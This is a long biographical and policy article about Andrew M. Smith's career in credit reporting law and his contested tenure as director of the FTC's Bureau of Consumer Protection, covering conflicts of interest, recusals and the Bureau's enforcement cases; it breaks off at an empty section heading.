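# Andrew Smith: from consumer finance lawyer to director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection

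## Legal training and work in credit reporting law before 2018

Andrew M. Smith is an American lawyer who specialises in credit reporting and consumer finance. From May 2018 to January 2021 he directed the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The commissioners split over his appointment because of the companies he had represented. In April 2020 he wrote guidance for businesses on artificial intelligence, modelled on credit law. He had joined the FTC from the law firm Covington & Burling, which announced his return in March 2021 (Covington, 2021).

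Smith has a BA in history from Williams College and a law degree from William & Mary. His published biographies omit the years of both degrees and any work before 1997. He was senior counsel and acting assistant general counsel at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, from 1997 to 2000, according to *Andrew Smith Named Director of FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection*, a note on his appointment by the law firm Kelley Drye. He next worked at the FTC from 2001 to 2005, though the law firm Hunton gives 2004 as the end date. He then became a partner at Morrison & Foerster, and moved to Covington in November 2014.

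### The FTC and its consumer protection bureau

Congress designed the FTC to have five commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. They oversee the Bureau of Competition, the Bureau of Economics and the Bureau of Consumer Protection. Staff at the Bureau of Consumer Protection investigate and sue companies, draft rules and educate the public. The commissioners vote on lawsuits and rules, but the Bureau's director strongly influences which ones reach them. During Smith's time as director, the Bureau had over 400 lawyers and other professionals and an annual budget of more than $200 million, according to Covington.

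Much of this work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Section 5 can therefore cover both a false claim for a diet pill and a badly secured database. However, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5.

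### A refused loan under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Smith specialises in a narrower and much more detailed statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), which governs the data businesses use to make decisions about credit, jobs, insurance and housing. A single refused loan can show how its parts work together.

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan. Two years ago her credit card issuer recorded a payment as ninety days late, although she had paid on time and the issuer had credited the money to somebody else. The issuer sends its account records to the credit bureaus every month, which makes it a *furnisher* under the FCRA. It doesn't need her consent to send them, but it may not pass on information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate.

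A credit bureau merges this record with those of her other lenders. A business that compiles and sells consumer data for eligibility decisions is a *consumer reporting agency*, a term that covers tenant screeners as well as the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and it must leave out most bad news after seven years. It must also have procedures to ensure that reports go only to buyers with a "permissible purpose", as the FTC told the Senate in 2018. Deciding on a loan she has asked for is one such purpose.

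The bank buys her report, sees the late payment and turns her down. The FCRA leaves the lending decision to the bank but requires it to send her an *adverse action notice*. A business must send one when it refuses a consumer, or offers her worse terms, because of a consumer report. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and states that she can get a free copy and dispute what is in it.

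She gets the copy, finds the false entry and disputes it. The agency then has thirty days, or forty-five in some cases, to investigate. It refers the dispute to the card issuer, which has to check its own records, and the agency must correct or delete anything that is wrong or can't be verified. If the issuer stands by the entry, she can add a short statement to her file, or sue. This process leaves consumers to catch most of the errors, since they have the strongest reason to care, even though they see the least of the records. It depends heavily on the notice, because without one she may never learn why the bank refused her.

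A second statute applies to the same refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status, and it entitles her to the bank's main reasons for refusing. Discrimination can occur without prejudice. For example, the bank's scoring model might not use race but still give lower scores to all applicants from certain neighbourhoods, most of whom are Black. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for unequal effects on a protected group from a rule or model that is neutral on its face. A lender can defend such a rule by showing that it meets a real business need, but the defence fails if another rule would meet that need with less harm. ECOA does not mention effects, and lawyers have argued for decades over whether it covers them. Under the federal regulation that implemented ECOA throughout the years before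 2018, it could.

### The FACT Act rules

Smith's first job at the FTC was as assistant to the Bureau's director, who for most of that time was Howard Beales. Provisions of the FCRA that stopped states from passing stricter credit reporting laws were then about to expire, and the industry badly wanted to keep them. Consumer groups wanted help against identity theft. Congress gave something to each in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 (FACT Act), which amended the FCRA and required the agencies to produce a long list of rules and studies.

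According to the FTC's announcement of his later appointment, Smith was the agency's lead staffer on its effort to get the Act passed, and he then led "dozens" of rulemaking and research projects under it. Covington's current biography gives a smaller, more exact count: he led a team that developed and drafted ten rules and six studies. Kelley Drye gives the same numbers but credits him only with helping to draft them. Employers tend to be generous in such notices, but the accounts agree that he managed the programme, which involved an unusual amount of law for a lawyer in his position.

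None of these biographies lists the sixteen, but the rules the FTC published in 2004 and early 2005 give a fair idea of the work. One set of definitions set out what counts as identity theft and what proof of identity a victim must show. Another rule specified the opt-out notice on "prescreened" offers, which lenders send unrequested after buying a list of people who meet their criteria. A third barred nationwide credit bureaus from reorganising to escape their duties.

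The best known is the rule on free annual credit reports. Before the FACT Act, a consumer who had not recently been refused something such as a loan usually had to pay up to $9 to see her own file, so most people looked only after something had gone wrong. The Act entitled everyone to one free report every twelve months from each nationwide bureau. This was difficult to carry out because the three bureaus were competitors that sold reports to consumers and now had to give them away. The FTC's June 2004 rule required them to run one joint service, with a single website, telephone number and postal address, and to plan for the likely volume of requests. It also staggered the start, from the western states in December 2004 to the eastern ones in September 2005. Consumers could now check for free for errors, such as a false late payment, before applying for a loan.

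The disposal rule, issued in November 2004, covered how businesses get rid of credit reports. A tenant's report contains a name, a Social Security number and a list of accounts, and a thief can take a discarded paper copy from a landlord's dustbin. The rule applies to businesses of any size under the FTC's jurisdiction that hold information from consumer reports, and requires them to take "reasonable measures" against unauthorised access when disposing of it. The FTC's examples included shredding, burning or pulverising paper so that it can't be reconstructed, erasing or destroying disks, and looking into a disposal contractor before hiring one. The FTC left the choice of method open because a landlord with two flats and a national bank face very different risks and costs. The rule did not require businesses to throw reports away, so they could keep them for as long as they liked.

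The studies took longer. The main one, on the accuracy of credit reports, began in 2004, but the FTC didn't publish its principal results until 2013, long after Smith had left. About one in five consumers in the sample had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category as a result, which could mean a cheaper loan.

### Private practice

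Smith spent the next thirteen years advising the companies that had to follow these rules. According to Covington (2014), when he joined the firm he already advised banks, non-bank lenders, credit bureaus, technology companies and their vendors on subjects from fair credit reporting to data security and lending discrimination. The names of his clients later became the main issue in the fight over his appointment. Much of his work involved the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 and which took over most rule-writing under the FCRA. In January 2016 the firm formed a consumer finance practice and chose Smith and a new partner, Eric Mogilnicki, to lead it, according to Covington's *Firm Launches Practice Group Focused on CFPB Issues* (2016). Smith was also vice chair of the American Bar Association's Consumer Financial Services Committee by 2014 and its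 chair by 2018.

In these years he publicly supported new kinds of lender. In January 2018 he testified about financial technology to a House subcommittee and, according to Kelley Drye's summary, asked for legislation to make clear that a bank remains the lender whatever vendor or service provider it uses. A bank can generally charge borrowers in every state the interest that its home state allows. An online company that finds borrowers and makes the loans through a partner bank benefits from this rule, unless a court decides that the company is the true lender and that the cap in the borrower's own state applies. In February Smith argued in *The Hill* that such partnerships would give the middle class more ways to borrow, and he backed a bipartisan bill on the subject. Consumer groups opposed such bills because they saw them as a way round state limits on high-cost loans.

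### The Senate hearing after the Equifax breach

In September 2017 Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken Social Security numbers and other records of 143 million Americans, a count that later rose to about 148 million. The Senate Banking Committee held two hearings on the breach that October. At the first, Equifax's former chief executive, Richard F. Smith, conceded in *Prepared Testimony of Richard F. Smith* (2017) that the company had failed in its responsibility to protect the data. Andrew Smith testified at the second, *Consumer Data Security and the Credit Bureaus* (2017), on 17 October, on behalf of the Consumer Data Industry Association, the credit bureaus' trade group. The committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, said in *Crapo Statement at Data Security Hearing* (2017) that members wanted to know how the law regulated the bureaus and whether it had gaps for Congress to fill.

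Smith argued on the industry's behalf that credit reports are a check on human bias. Kelley Drye reported his answer that existing regulation protected consumers well enough and that the bureaus should not owe a fiduciary duty to the people whose data they collect. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to put the other person's interests before its own. The District Sentinel recorded him saying that giving consumers more control over the sharing of their data could threaten the credit system. Smith was presenting a trade association's case, so his testimony is imperfect evidence of what he himself believed.

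The claim about bias is partly right. A loan officer who can see an applicant's payment record has less room to judge by accent or surname. But the record itself can reflect the effects of other people's prejudice. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), an advocacy coalition, objects that credit reporting penalises people of colour and people with little wealth for missed payments on essential services, and it wants Congress to set up a public system instead. This is the disparate impact problem again, and Smith's point does not resolve it. In a 2007 study of car insurance that the FACT Act required, the FTC found that credit-based scores did predict claims, and that Black and Hispanic consumers had markedly lower scores on average.

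The industry could point to plenty of law on data security. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the FTC's Safeguards Rule required a credit bureau to keep a written security programme, put somebody in charge of it, assess its risks, test its defences and supervise its contractors. The FCRA required it to check who was buying reports and for what purpose. The disposal rule covered discarded records, and Section 5 applied to careless security in general. Enforcement was weaker. Officials from the FTC and the CFPB appeared before the same committee in July 2018 and acknowledged that the CFPB could not enforce against data breaches and that the FTC could not impose civil penalties for them, Dodd Frank Update reported. The Congressional Research Service's *The Equifax Data Breach* raised the question of whether the CFPB, which already supervised the larger credit bureaus, should have explicit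 authority over their cybersecurity.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, was angrier about the business itself. *Senate panel criticizes business practices of credit reporting agencies* (Downs, 2017) reports that he told Smith the bureaus took his data without permission, sold it, paid him nothing and had "no obligation or interest" in helping him correct a mistake. The FCRA does oblige bureaus to investigate disputes. Kennedy had a better case about their interest, because lenders are their main customers and a consumer who dislikes how a bureau treats her cannot take her file elsewhere. The CFPB had received more than 185,000 complaints about credit reporting companies since 2012, many of them about wrong information or trouble with disputes. That is a small number beside the roughly 200 million Americans with files, but only debt collectors drew more complaints. Kennedy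 said Smith's clients should come forward with specific reforms, "not platitudes, not bromides". The law professor Sovern, in *More Tough Talk in the Senate About the Equifax Data Breach*, found the remarks especially interesting because they came from a Republican who was still undecided on a CFPB rule about arbitration.

Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wanted to change the default so that a bureau would release a file only if the consumer opted in, since the consumer is the one seeking the loan. EPIC (2017) also called for free lifetime credit monitoring, limits on private use of the Social Security number, and a national credit freeze, which blocks a bureau from releasing a file until the consumer lifts it. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, sided with Smith and warned that an overreaction could leave lenders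 without information they need.

Smith's warning is weaker against a freeze or an opt-in than against deletion, which Rotenberg also wanted consumers to have. A freeze or an opt-in leaves the file whole, and a borrower who wants a loan will release it to the bank, so the main losers would be companies that use files to market to people who have not asked. But if borrowers could delete their defaults and keep the rest, lenders could no longer trust that a clean file meant a clean history, and they would have to charge careful borrowers for the risk of the others. Rotenberg replied that a lender could count the absence of background information against an applicant. That works for an empty file, but not for a long one from which somebody has removed a single bad account, because the lender cannot see that anything is missing.

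Congress adopted the mildest of these ideas. In May 2018 the President signed a law that made credit freezes free, as described in RegReport's *Senate Banking reviews Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018). The bureaus could still sell a person's file without asking, unless that person had frozen it.

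## The 2018 appointment and the dispute over conflicts of interest

Joseph Simons, a Republican, became FTC chairman in May 2018, days after the Senate confirmed a new set of commissioners. He had senior posts to fill. The chairman picks the bureau directors, but the Commission must approve them. Chopra, one of the two new Democrats, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that for decades chairs had put forward people who won unanimous support.

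On 11 May the New York Times reported that Simons was expected to choose Smith to head the Bureau of Consumer Protection. Smith had recently represented Facebook, Uber and Equifax, and the FTC was investigating or had investigated all three.

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Brian Schatz, objected to Smith's appointment in a letter of 14 May 2018. They accepted that he had "every right to represent corporations that have harmed consumers", but found it impossible to believe that such a lawyer was the best candidate. They asked Simons to delay the vote and answer seven questions by 25 May. They wanted, among other things, a list of Smith's recent clients and of Covington's cases before the FTC, a promise that he would get no exemption from the ethics rules, and any analysis of how his absences would affect the Bureau.

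Simons did not wait, and on 16 May the FTC announced that the commissioners had approved Smith by three votes to two, with the Republicans in favour and Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter against. The commissioners voted without holding a meeting, according to The Intercept's *An Equifax and Facebook Lawyer Will Now Run the FTC’s Bureau*. They approved the other three appointees, the heads of the competition and economics bureaus and the general counsel, 5-0. Mudge (2018), in *New Commission Is in the News*, a post for the law firm Venable, could not remember a Bureau director's appointment attracting so much attention. Smith started the following week, taking over from Reilly Dolan, a long-serving FTC lawyer who had been acting director.

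### How recusal worked

Two rules governed when Smith had to recuse himself, or withdraw from a matter because of a conflict of interest. President Trump's Executive Order 13770, issued in 2017, barred political appointees for two years from "any particular matter involving specific parties" that was directly and substantially related to a former employer or client. Former clients were those the appointee had personally served in the two years before taking office. Under an older federal ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, officials needed their agency's permission to take part in such a matter if they had served one of the parties as a lawyer within the past year, or if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality.

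Smith last worked at Covington in May 2018, so the regulation's one-year period had run out by May 2019, while the order's two-year period lasted until May 2020. When the Facebook and Equifax cases ended in July 2019, the order was the main rule keeping him out of them. Neither fixed period applied during his last eight months in office.

Both rules depend on the words "specific parties". An investigation of the Equifax breach has a specific party, Equifax, and an official who used to be its lawyer could favour it. A regulation on how all financial companies must protect their data has no specific parties, even though Equifax would have to obey it. The distinction is practical, because an agency would lose many of the people who understood the industry if specialists had to keep out of every regulation that affected their old clients. Its weakness is that a regulation can be worth far more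 to a credit bureau than the outcome of any one case.

Simons said that when a director is recused, career managers and staff allocate the resources and prepare the recommendations, and the commissioners decide, as they do in any other case (Stone, 2018, *Andrew Smith Named Director, FTC’s Bureau of Consumer Protection*). But Slaughter wrote that the plan for leading the Bureau on all the matters affected by Smith's conflicts remained unclear to her.

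### The two lists of clients

Smith would not name the rest of the companies on his recusal list when he took the job. Most of what is known about the list comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposed him and requested his records under the Freedom of Information Act.

In June 2018 the FTC gave the group his financial disclosure form. It listed 54 clients and showed that Covington had paid him $1,612,500 in the previous year, according to The Intercept's *Trump Has Appointed Some Major Corporate Cronies*. The clients included most of the large American banks, Amazon, Microsoft, Disney, the drug industry's trade association and the partnership that built the Dallas Cowboys' stadium. They also included several high-cost lenders and their trade group, the Online Lenders Alliance.

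Public Citizen had also asked how the FTC would keep Smith away from his old clients' cases. In August the agency sent 479 pages, almost all wholly or partly blacked out. Gregg (2018) complained on the group's behalf in *Government Hides Corporate-Backed FTC Leader’s Public Records, Suggests Existence of Ethics Conflicts* that the documents "quite literally say nothing". One of the few legible emails came from an adviser to Chopra, who wanted a list of the Bureau's matters involving Covington. The Bureau's chief of staff sent a list, which the FTC redacted.

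Public Citizen appealed, and the FTC then released a list of 120 companies whose cases Smith could not work on. Public Citizen published the list on 6 December with *Federal Trade Commission’s Andrew Smith Has Conflicts With 120 Companies* (2018).

The most likely reason for the increase from 54 to 120 is that the two documents served different purposes. The form was about money, and Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Reveals That FTC’s Consumer Protection Head Has Many Conflicts* (2018) describes the clients on it as those for whom he had provided more than $5,000 of legal services. The later list was about conflicts of interest, which can also involve clients for whom he had done less work.

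That would also explain why Facebook was on the December list but, according to The Intercept, not on the June form. In its June announcement, Public Citizen said Facebook was on the form. The Intercept is probably right, because its reporter had the document and remarked on the missing name.

The count of 120 somewhat exaggerates the problem because many of the companies, as Smith pointed out, were banks, which the FTC does not usually regulate. His conflict with JPMorgan Chase or Wells Fargo therefore had little effect on the Bureau's work. The other conflicts are harder to dismiss. Boing Boing's hostile article *Top FTC official is so such a corporate shill* (2018) singled out Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Smith knew credit reporting law better than almost anybody at the agency, but he could not work on a case against any of these three big credit bureaus.

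### His work for Equifax and AMG Services

Warren called Smith "Equifax's hired gun". Equifax was a client, according to the disclosure form, but the published accounts contain little about what he did for it. Kelley Drye wrote that he had represented Equifax, Facebook and Uber in investigations and FTC settlements over data breaches, but did not name a case. The senators wrote in their letter that he had "defended Equifax before Congress" in 2017. That fairly describes the effect, but his client that day was the Consumer Data Industry Association, the credit bureaus' trade group.

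Smith's critics put the most emphasis on his role in an older case, the FTC's lawsuit against AMG Services. AMG was a payday lender, a business that makes small, short loans at very high interest, and a network of companies run by the racing driver Scott Tucker was behind it. The FTC sued in early 2012, alleging deception and illegal threats against borrowers who could not pay. The fullest account of Smith's role is a New York Times article republished by Pulse Kenya as *Lawyer for payday lenders will lead consumer protection unit*. Smith was then at Morrison & Foerster, whose team worked on the case for about six months. He said he had only advised his client, technically a company overseen by an Indian tribal council, on the law the FTC enforces. He and other defence lawyers, including Tucker's personal lawyer, Timothy Muir, met the agency's lawyers at least once.

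In October 2016 a federal judge in Nevada ordered payment of $1.3 billion, the largest award the FTC had won up to then. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2021. In January 2018 another court sentenced Tucker to more than sixteen years in prison for running a lending business that charged as much as 1,000 per cent interest. Muir was sentenced to seven years.

Other reports got this history wrong. Public Citizen dated the work to 2015, and The Intercept said Smith did it while at Covington, which he did not join until late 2014. Several described him simply as Tucker's lawyer. Smith would not say whether he had ever spoken to Tucker, because he was unsure whether client confidentiality allowed it, and he questioned whether it mattered.

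Smith's work for the tribal businesses in 2012 matters somewhat. He defended it by saying that everyone deserves a good lawyer and that the businesses believed they were helping people. That justifies taking the client, and in 2012 no court had convicted anybody. But it does not address Warren's objection that the FTC should choose somebody with a record of protecting consumers. The case had little to do with recusal, because work from 2012 fell outside the fixed periods in both rules. The online lenders he had represented more recently at Covington were a much more practical difficulty, because the Bureau sues such companies.

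### The cases he missed

Chopra complained that the Bureau's director should direct the agency's work as its "quarterback", and that Smith's conflicts of interest would keep him out of too much of it. Smith would be barred from using much of the expertise for which the FTC was hiring him. Chopra did not accuse him of dishonesty or incompetence.

Simons replied that the agency could not recruit very good people without some conflicts and that it could readily handle recusals. Alan Kaplinsky, who chaired the consumer finance practice at the law firm Ballard Spahr, agreed in *Andrew M. Smith Is Fighting Consumer Fraud*, a 2019 profile for AARP, the organisation for older Americans. "When he has a conflict, he turns it over to somebody else," he said. "I don't think anything gets lost." Kaplinsky had worked with Smith and advised the same industry, so he was well placed to judge Smith's ability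 but was hardly neutral.

Smith told AARP that he had stayed out of only four cases and was busy with hundreds of others. He had made a similar point the previous December, saying "It's a big world out there" when The Verge asked him about the 120 companies for *The FTC’s top consumer protection official can’t go after Facebook* (2018).

Four out of hundreds is very few, but their importance depends on which four they were. The profile does not name them, though Facebook and Equifax were almost certainly two of them.

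Facebook had been under an FTC order since 2012 not to mislead users about the privacy of their data, which allowed the government to seek a fine. The FTC opened its investigation in 2018, after it emerged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of users. On 24 July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month of its revenue, and to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. The FTC said the penalty was almost twenty times the largest previously imposed anywhere for a privacy or data security violation.

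The documents support Simons's account of who does the work when a director is recused, and they show little sign of disruption. The FTC named James Kohm of the Bureau as the staff contact for the settlement, and the Department of Justice, which filed the case, credited its own lawyers and staff of the FTC's Division of Enforcement. Smith was not among the officials at the press conference. Emails released by the FTC (2019) show Kohm and four colleagues, Robin Moore, Reenah Kim, Linda Kopp and Laura Koss, dealing with Facebook and its lawyers. Moore and Kim were already doing so in April 2018, a month before Smith arrived, and Moore was still doing so in June 2019, when staff were arranging for Simons to speak to the company.

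But career staff have opinions too, and it matters who leads them. *Facebook Data Scandals Stoke Criticism That a Privacy Watchdog Too Rarely Bites* (Confessore and Kang, 2018) reported that Kohm drafted a memo in spring 2018 on whether to discipline Facebook, and that he disagreed with the lawmakers and former officials who were calling for tough action. A director without a conflict could have backed or overruled him before anything reached the commissioners. The commissioners approved the settlement 3-2, with Chopra and Slaughter again in the minority. A different director might have brought them a different proposal, though the three who approved this one would still have made the final decision.

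In the same week, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle claims by the FTC, the CFPB and the states over the 2017 breach. Of this, $275 million was penalties, which the FTC's chart credits to the CFPB and the states because the FTC could not impose any itself. Most of the rest was for consumers. Bartz had reported for Reuters on the day of the vote that Smith would be recused from the Equifax investigation.

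So Smith's figure is believable, and it answers Public Citizen's claim that he was "literally not able to do his job". It answers Chopra less well, because he had written about "high-profile and consequential matters", not their number. The two biggest privacy and data security settlements of Smith's time in office went ahead without him. A count of recusals also leaves out any investigation the Bureau decided not to open, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether having a director with 120 former clients affected those decisions.

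### Rules that recusal did not reach

Chopra said he was "particularly concerned" about rulemaking and broad policy. The ethics rules allowed Smith to work on both, but Chopra thought Smith's participation might look like a conflict of interest and so undermine the staff's work, and he wanted the Commission to address this in advance. The senators had asked Simons whether Smith would withdraw from any rulemaking that could affect a past client, which would have gone further than the law required.

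Smith had no duty to step aside from rulemaking, so Simons's main defence, that career staff would take over whenever Smith stepped aside, didn't apply to it. Covington later advertised that Smith had overseen the Bureau's rulemaking on subjects including the security of financial data, which the credit bureaus hold in enormous quantities.

Chopra alleged only an appearance of conflict, and working on a rule is not evidence of bending it. People who knew Smith thought he was unlikely to do so. A post welcoming the appointment, Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC approves appointment of Andrew Smith to head Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2018), called him "a very fair-minded attorney who studiously called the shots as he saw them". This was a character reference from an industry lawyer's blog, and an outsider worried about the rules would have had little other evidence to consider.

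### Public confidence and the revolving door

In a statement quoted in ThinkProgress' *Lawyer who repped Equifax will run office that investigates Equifax*, Slaughter warned that a director "barred from leading on data privacy and security matters" could undermine public confidence in the Commission. Good work by the staff would not fully answer this concern, because the public mostly sees who is in charge. Simons said he was disappointed in his two colleagues for creating "unnecessary controversy" and called Smith one of the country's best and most experienced consumer protection lawyers. But even critics thought Smith knowledgeable and hard-working, so Simons was defending the point least in dispute. The FTC then redacted the documents on how it would manage the conflicts, which strengthened Slaughter's case.

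The broadest charge was that Smith's appointment was another example of the revolving door, the movement of lawyers between an agency and the companies it polices. Critics fear that such lawyers bring their clients' outlook with them or go easy on future employers. Simons noted in reply that the FTC had long hired private lawyers with potential conflicts.

Public Citizen's own research supports his account of the history. In *The FTC’s Big Tech Revolving Door Problem*, Claypool examined two decades of commissioners and directors of the consumer protection and competition bureaus. Of 41 officials, 31 had served corporate interests on FTC matters before joining, after leaving, or both, and 26 had such ties to technology companies. They came from both parties. Equifax had also been a client of Thomas Pahl, acting director of the Bureau in 2017 and 2018. On the day they split over Smith, the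 commissioners approved Bruce Hoffman, who had served 62 corporate clients, including Google, as head of the competition bureau. Chopra voted for Hoffman and called his private sector experience "a true asset".

Claypool thinks these ties may help explain why the FTC has been slow to enforce the law strictly. The study can't show that, because it examines officials' careers and not their decisions, and ties shared by three-quarters of the officials don't distinguish the lenient ones from the strict. It does make Smith look less unusual than the headlines did. He stood out because his clients included subjects of the Bureau's biggest open investigations. David Vladeck, who directed the Bureau from 2009 to 2012, thought it unusual for somebody in that job to be recused from some of the agency's most important cases, and wondered how far the recusals would extend.

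## The Bureau's work under Smith and his return to private practice

Smith's staff worked in Washington and eight regional offices. AARP reported in 2019 that he managed 450 employees and a budget of $170 million. Covington later gave a much higher budget figure, so either the budget grew or the two figures covered different things.

An FTC case starts with the staff, who collect documents, question witnesses and often negotiate a settlement before the FTC files a complaint. Their recommendation goes through the director to the commissioners, who can authorise a complaint if they have "reason to believe" that somebody has broken the law and think a case would be in the public interest. A judge must then sign any settlement in federal court, while in the FTC's own administrative cases the commissioners invite public comments on a settlement and vote again. So Smith could choose subjects, move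 staff between them and hold back a case he thought weak, but he could not sue or settle on his own authority.

Smith told AARP that his priorities were deceptive advertising, fake ratings and reviews, and the way companies sell financial services online. Privacy and data security came next, along with "the facilitators of fraud", such as payment processors and call centres. He also said that older Americans are not defrauded more often than other people but lose much more money when they are. On the balance between consumers and companies, he said, "We're not in business to protect companies," and he thought the Bureau would generally get the balance right if it kept asking how best to protect consumers. The hard part is deciding how much to demand of a company that has broken the law for the first time, and the Bureau's settlements are better evidence of how it did that than the interview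 is.

### Two hundred cases and a list of firsts

Smith summed up his tenure in a LinkedIn post, which the trade news site deBanked reprinted in *Andrew Smith Recalls Era as FTC Director* (2021). He wrote that, despite a government shutdown and a pandemic, the Bureau had brought more than 200 enforcement actions and won "billions of dollars in civil penalties and consumer redress". He listed its "firsts", including the first cases on fake reviews, fake rankings and small business financing, and the first fair lending case in more than a decade.

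Two hundred actions in thirty-two months is about 75 a year, which is believable for a staff of that size. The "billions" are also accurate, but most of the money was Facebook's $5 billion penalty, in a case Smith took no part in. Penalties go to the Treasury, not to consumers. The FTC (2020) counted $642 million in refunds to consumers from its cases in the 2020 fiscal year.

The firsts on the list are easier to check. Some are due in large part to timing, such as the first cases against contracts that forbid customers to post bad reviews, which Congress had outlawed only in 2016. Others involved businesses the Bureau had not pursued before.

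The fake review case was against Cure Encapsulations, which sold a weight-loss pill on Amazon. In February 2019 the FTC alleged that the owner, Naftula Jacobowitz, had paid a website to write reviews and had told its operator that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. The FTC also challenged claims that the pill blocked fat and could take off twenty pounds, and treated both the claims and the reviews as deception. The commissioners voted 5-0 for a settlement with a judgment of $12.8 million, which the FTC agreed to suspend once the defendants paid $50,000 and some overdue income tax.

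Smith's description of this case as a first is too broad. At the time, the FTC called it the agency's first case about fake *paid* reviews on an independent retail website. In a reply published in NBC Washington's *FTC Settles With Company Accused of Paying for Fake Online Reviews*, the company objected that the FTC had not accused it of buying any reviews after June 2015 and that most of the complaint concerned the weight-loss claims. The company was right that the $12.8 million was not an amount set for fake reviews.

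LendEDU, a comparison site for student loans and other financial products, told readers that payments from companies did not affect its ratings. The FTC's complaint quoted emails that suggested they did, according to Delaware Business Now's *Feds sue Delaware-founded LendEDU over rating, endorsement practices* (2020). When a lender fell from first place to third, LendEDU's chief executive told it that it could regain first place for $9.50 a click. A colleague later suggested $16.50, and the lender agreed to $15. The FTC also said that employees, or their family, friends and associates, had written or made up 90 per cent of LendEDU's 126 reviews on Trustpilot, according to Reed Smith's *FTC settles with financial company over fake rankings of financial products*. This was another deception case under Section 5. LendEDU had to pay $350,000, and the FTC approved the final order 4–0, with Slaughter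 not taking part.

The case against Globex Telecom came from Smith's interest in facilitators, the companies that help others break the law. Globex provided internet telephone service to Educare, which used it to sell worthless help with credit card interest rates, partly through illegal robocalls. The FTC and the state of Ohio sued Educare in July 2019 and later added Globex as a defendant. The FTC described this as its first case against an internet telephone provider under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which covers anyone who substantially helps a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule.

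The theory predated the label, since the FTC had used it in 2013 against CallFire, another calling service, as MS Law Group's *FTC targets VoIP service provider for role in alleged unlawful phone calls* pointed out. Globex was not a hard test of the theory. Nixon Peabody's *FTC shuts down VoIP provider* (2019) noted that Globex's owner allegedly controlled the whole scheme, so the FTC did not have to show how much an ordinary telephone company must know about its customers.

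The settlement may matter more than the legal theory. Globex agreed to pay $1.95 million, and its former chief executive, Mohammed Souheil, agreed to pay $150,000 of a $7.5 million judgment. The FTC also required Globex to screen its customers, turn away those who pay in cryptocurrency or have no public website or social media presence, and block calls with disguised origins. Globex must drop any telemarketer that receives three formal complaints in sixty days. The vote was 3-0. Slaughter and the Republican Christine Wilson did not take part.

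Smith did not name his fair lending case, but it was almost certainly the May 2020 case against Bronx Honda, a New York car dealer. The FTC alleged that the dealer told its sales staff to charge Black and Hispanic customers higher financing markups and not to do this to white customers. Black customers paid about $163 more in interest than similar white customers, and Hispanic customers about $211 more. The dealer also raised prices on the paperwork in the middle of a sale, which employees called adding "air money". The FTC sued under ECOA, the Truth in Lending Act and the FTC Act, and the commissioners voted 5-0 for a $1.5 million settlement that capped markups. By November nearly all of the money was on its way to customers.

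An instruction to overcharge people by race is deliberate discrimination, so the FTC did not need to rely on disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, welcomed the case in *Advocates praise FTC action on discrimination and abuse at car dealer* and urged the agency to do more. The group noted that the dealer also let employees set their own markups. Discrimination is much harder to prove when a dealer only gives employees that discretion and nobody orders them to discriminate.

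The small business cases concerned merchant cash advances, in which a company gives a shop or restaurant a lump sum and takes back a larger one through daily withdrawals from the recipient's bank account. The FTC sued RCG Advances in June 2020 and Yellowstone Capital, a pioneer of such advances, that August. It alleged that Yellowstone paid out less than promised and kept withdrawing money for days after customers had repaid in full. Yellowstone agreed to surrender more than $9.8 million, and the FTC approved the settlement 4-0. The FTC later sent 7,731 refund cheques. Smith could fairly claim credit for the lawsuit, but the settlement came almost three months after he left.

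### Settlements the Democrats thought too weak

The settlements with these five companies and their owners brought in about $14 million, less than a third of one per cent of Facebook's penalty. No commissioner voted against any of them. But a first case is supposed to warn other companies, and Chopra and Slaughter did not think every settlement was expensive enough to do so.

They objected most plainly in the case of Sunday Riley, a cosmetics company. The FTC alleged that for almost two years the company's managers, including Riley herself, used fake accounts to review their own products on Sephora's website and asked employees to do the same. After Sephora removed some of the reviews, the company obtained a private network service to hide where its reviews came from. The settlement, which the FTC announced in October 2019, banned such reviews but required no refunds, surrender of profits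 or admission of wrongdoing.

The two Democrats voted against it. Fortune (2019) quoted their view that the settlement was "unlikely to deter other would-be wrongdoers", since a company considering review fraud would weigh the likely gain against the likely cost. According to Manatt's *FTC Approves Final Consent Agreement With Sunday Riley*, the three Republicans replied that the order made Riley personally liable, required the company to instruct its staff about the law and exposed both to civil penalties for each future violation. The commissioners made the order final by the same 3-2 vote.

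The Republicans' answer deals with Sunday Riley but does little about other companies, which can read the order and conclude that a first offence carries no financial penalty. The law was partly to blame, because the FTC generally cannot fine a first offender under Section 5. But in 2019 the agency still believed it could ask a court to take away a company's profits, and here it chose not to. Working out how many jars of cream were sold because of the reviews would have been difficult but not impossible, and the dissenters had the better argument.

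### Data security orders, rules and the pandemic

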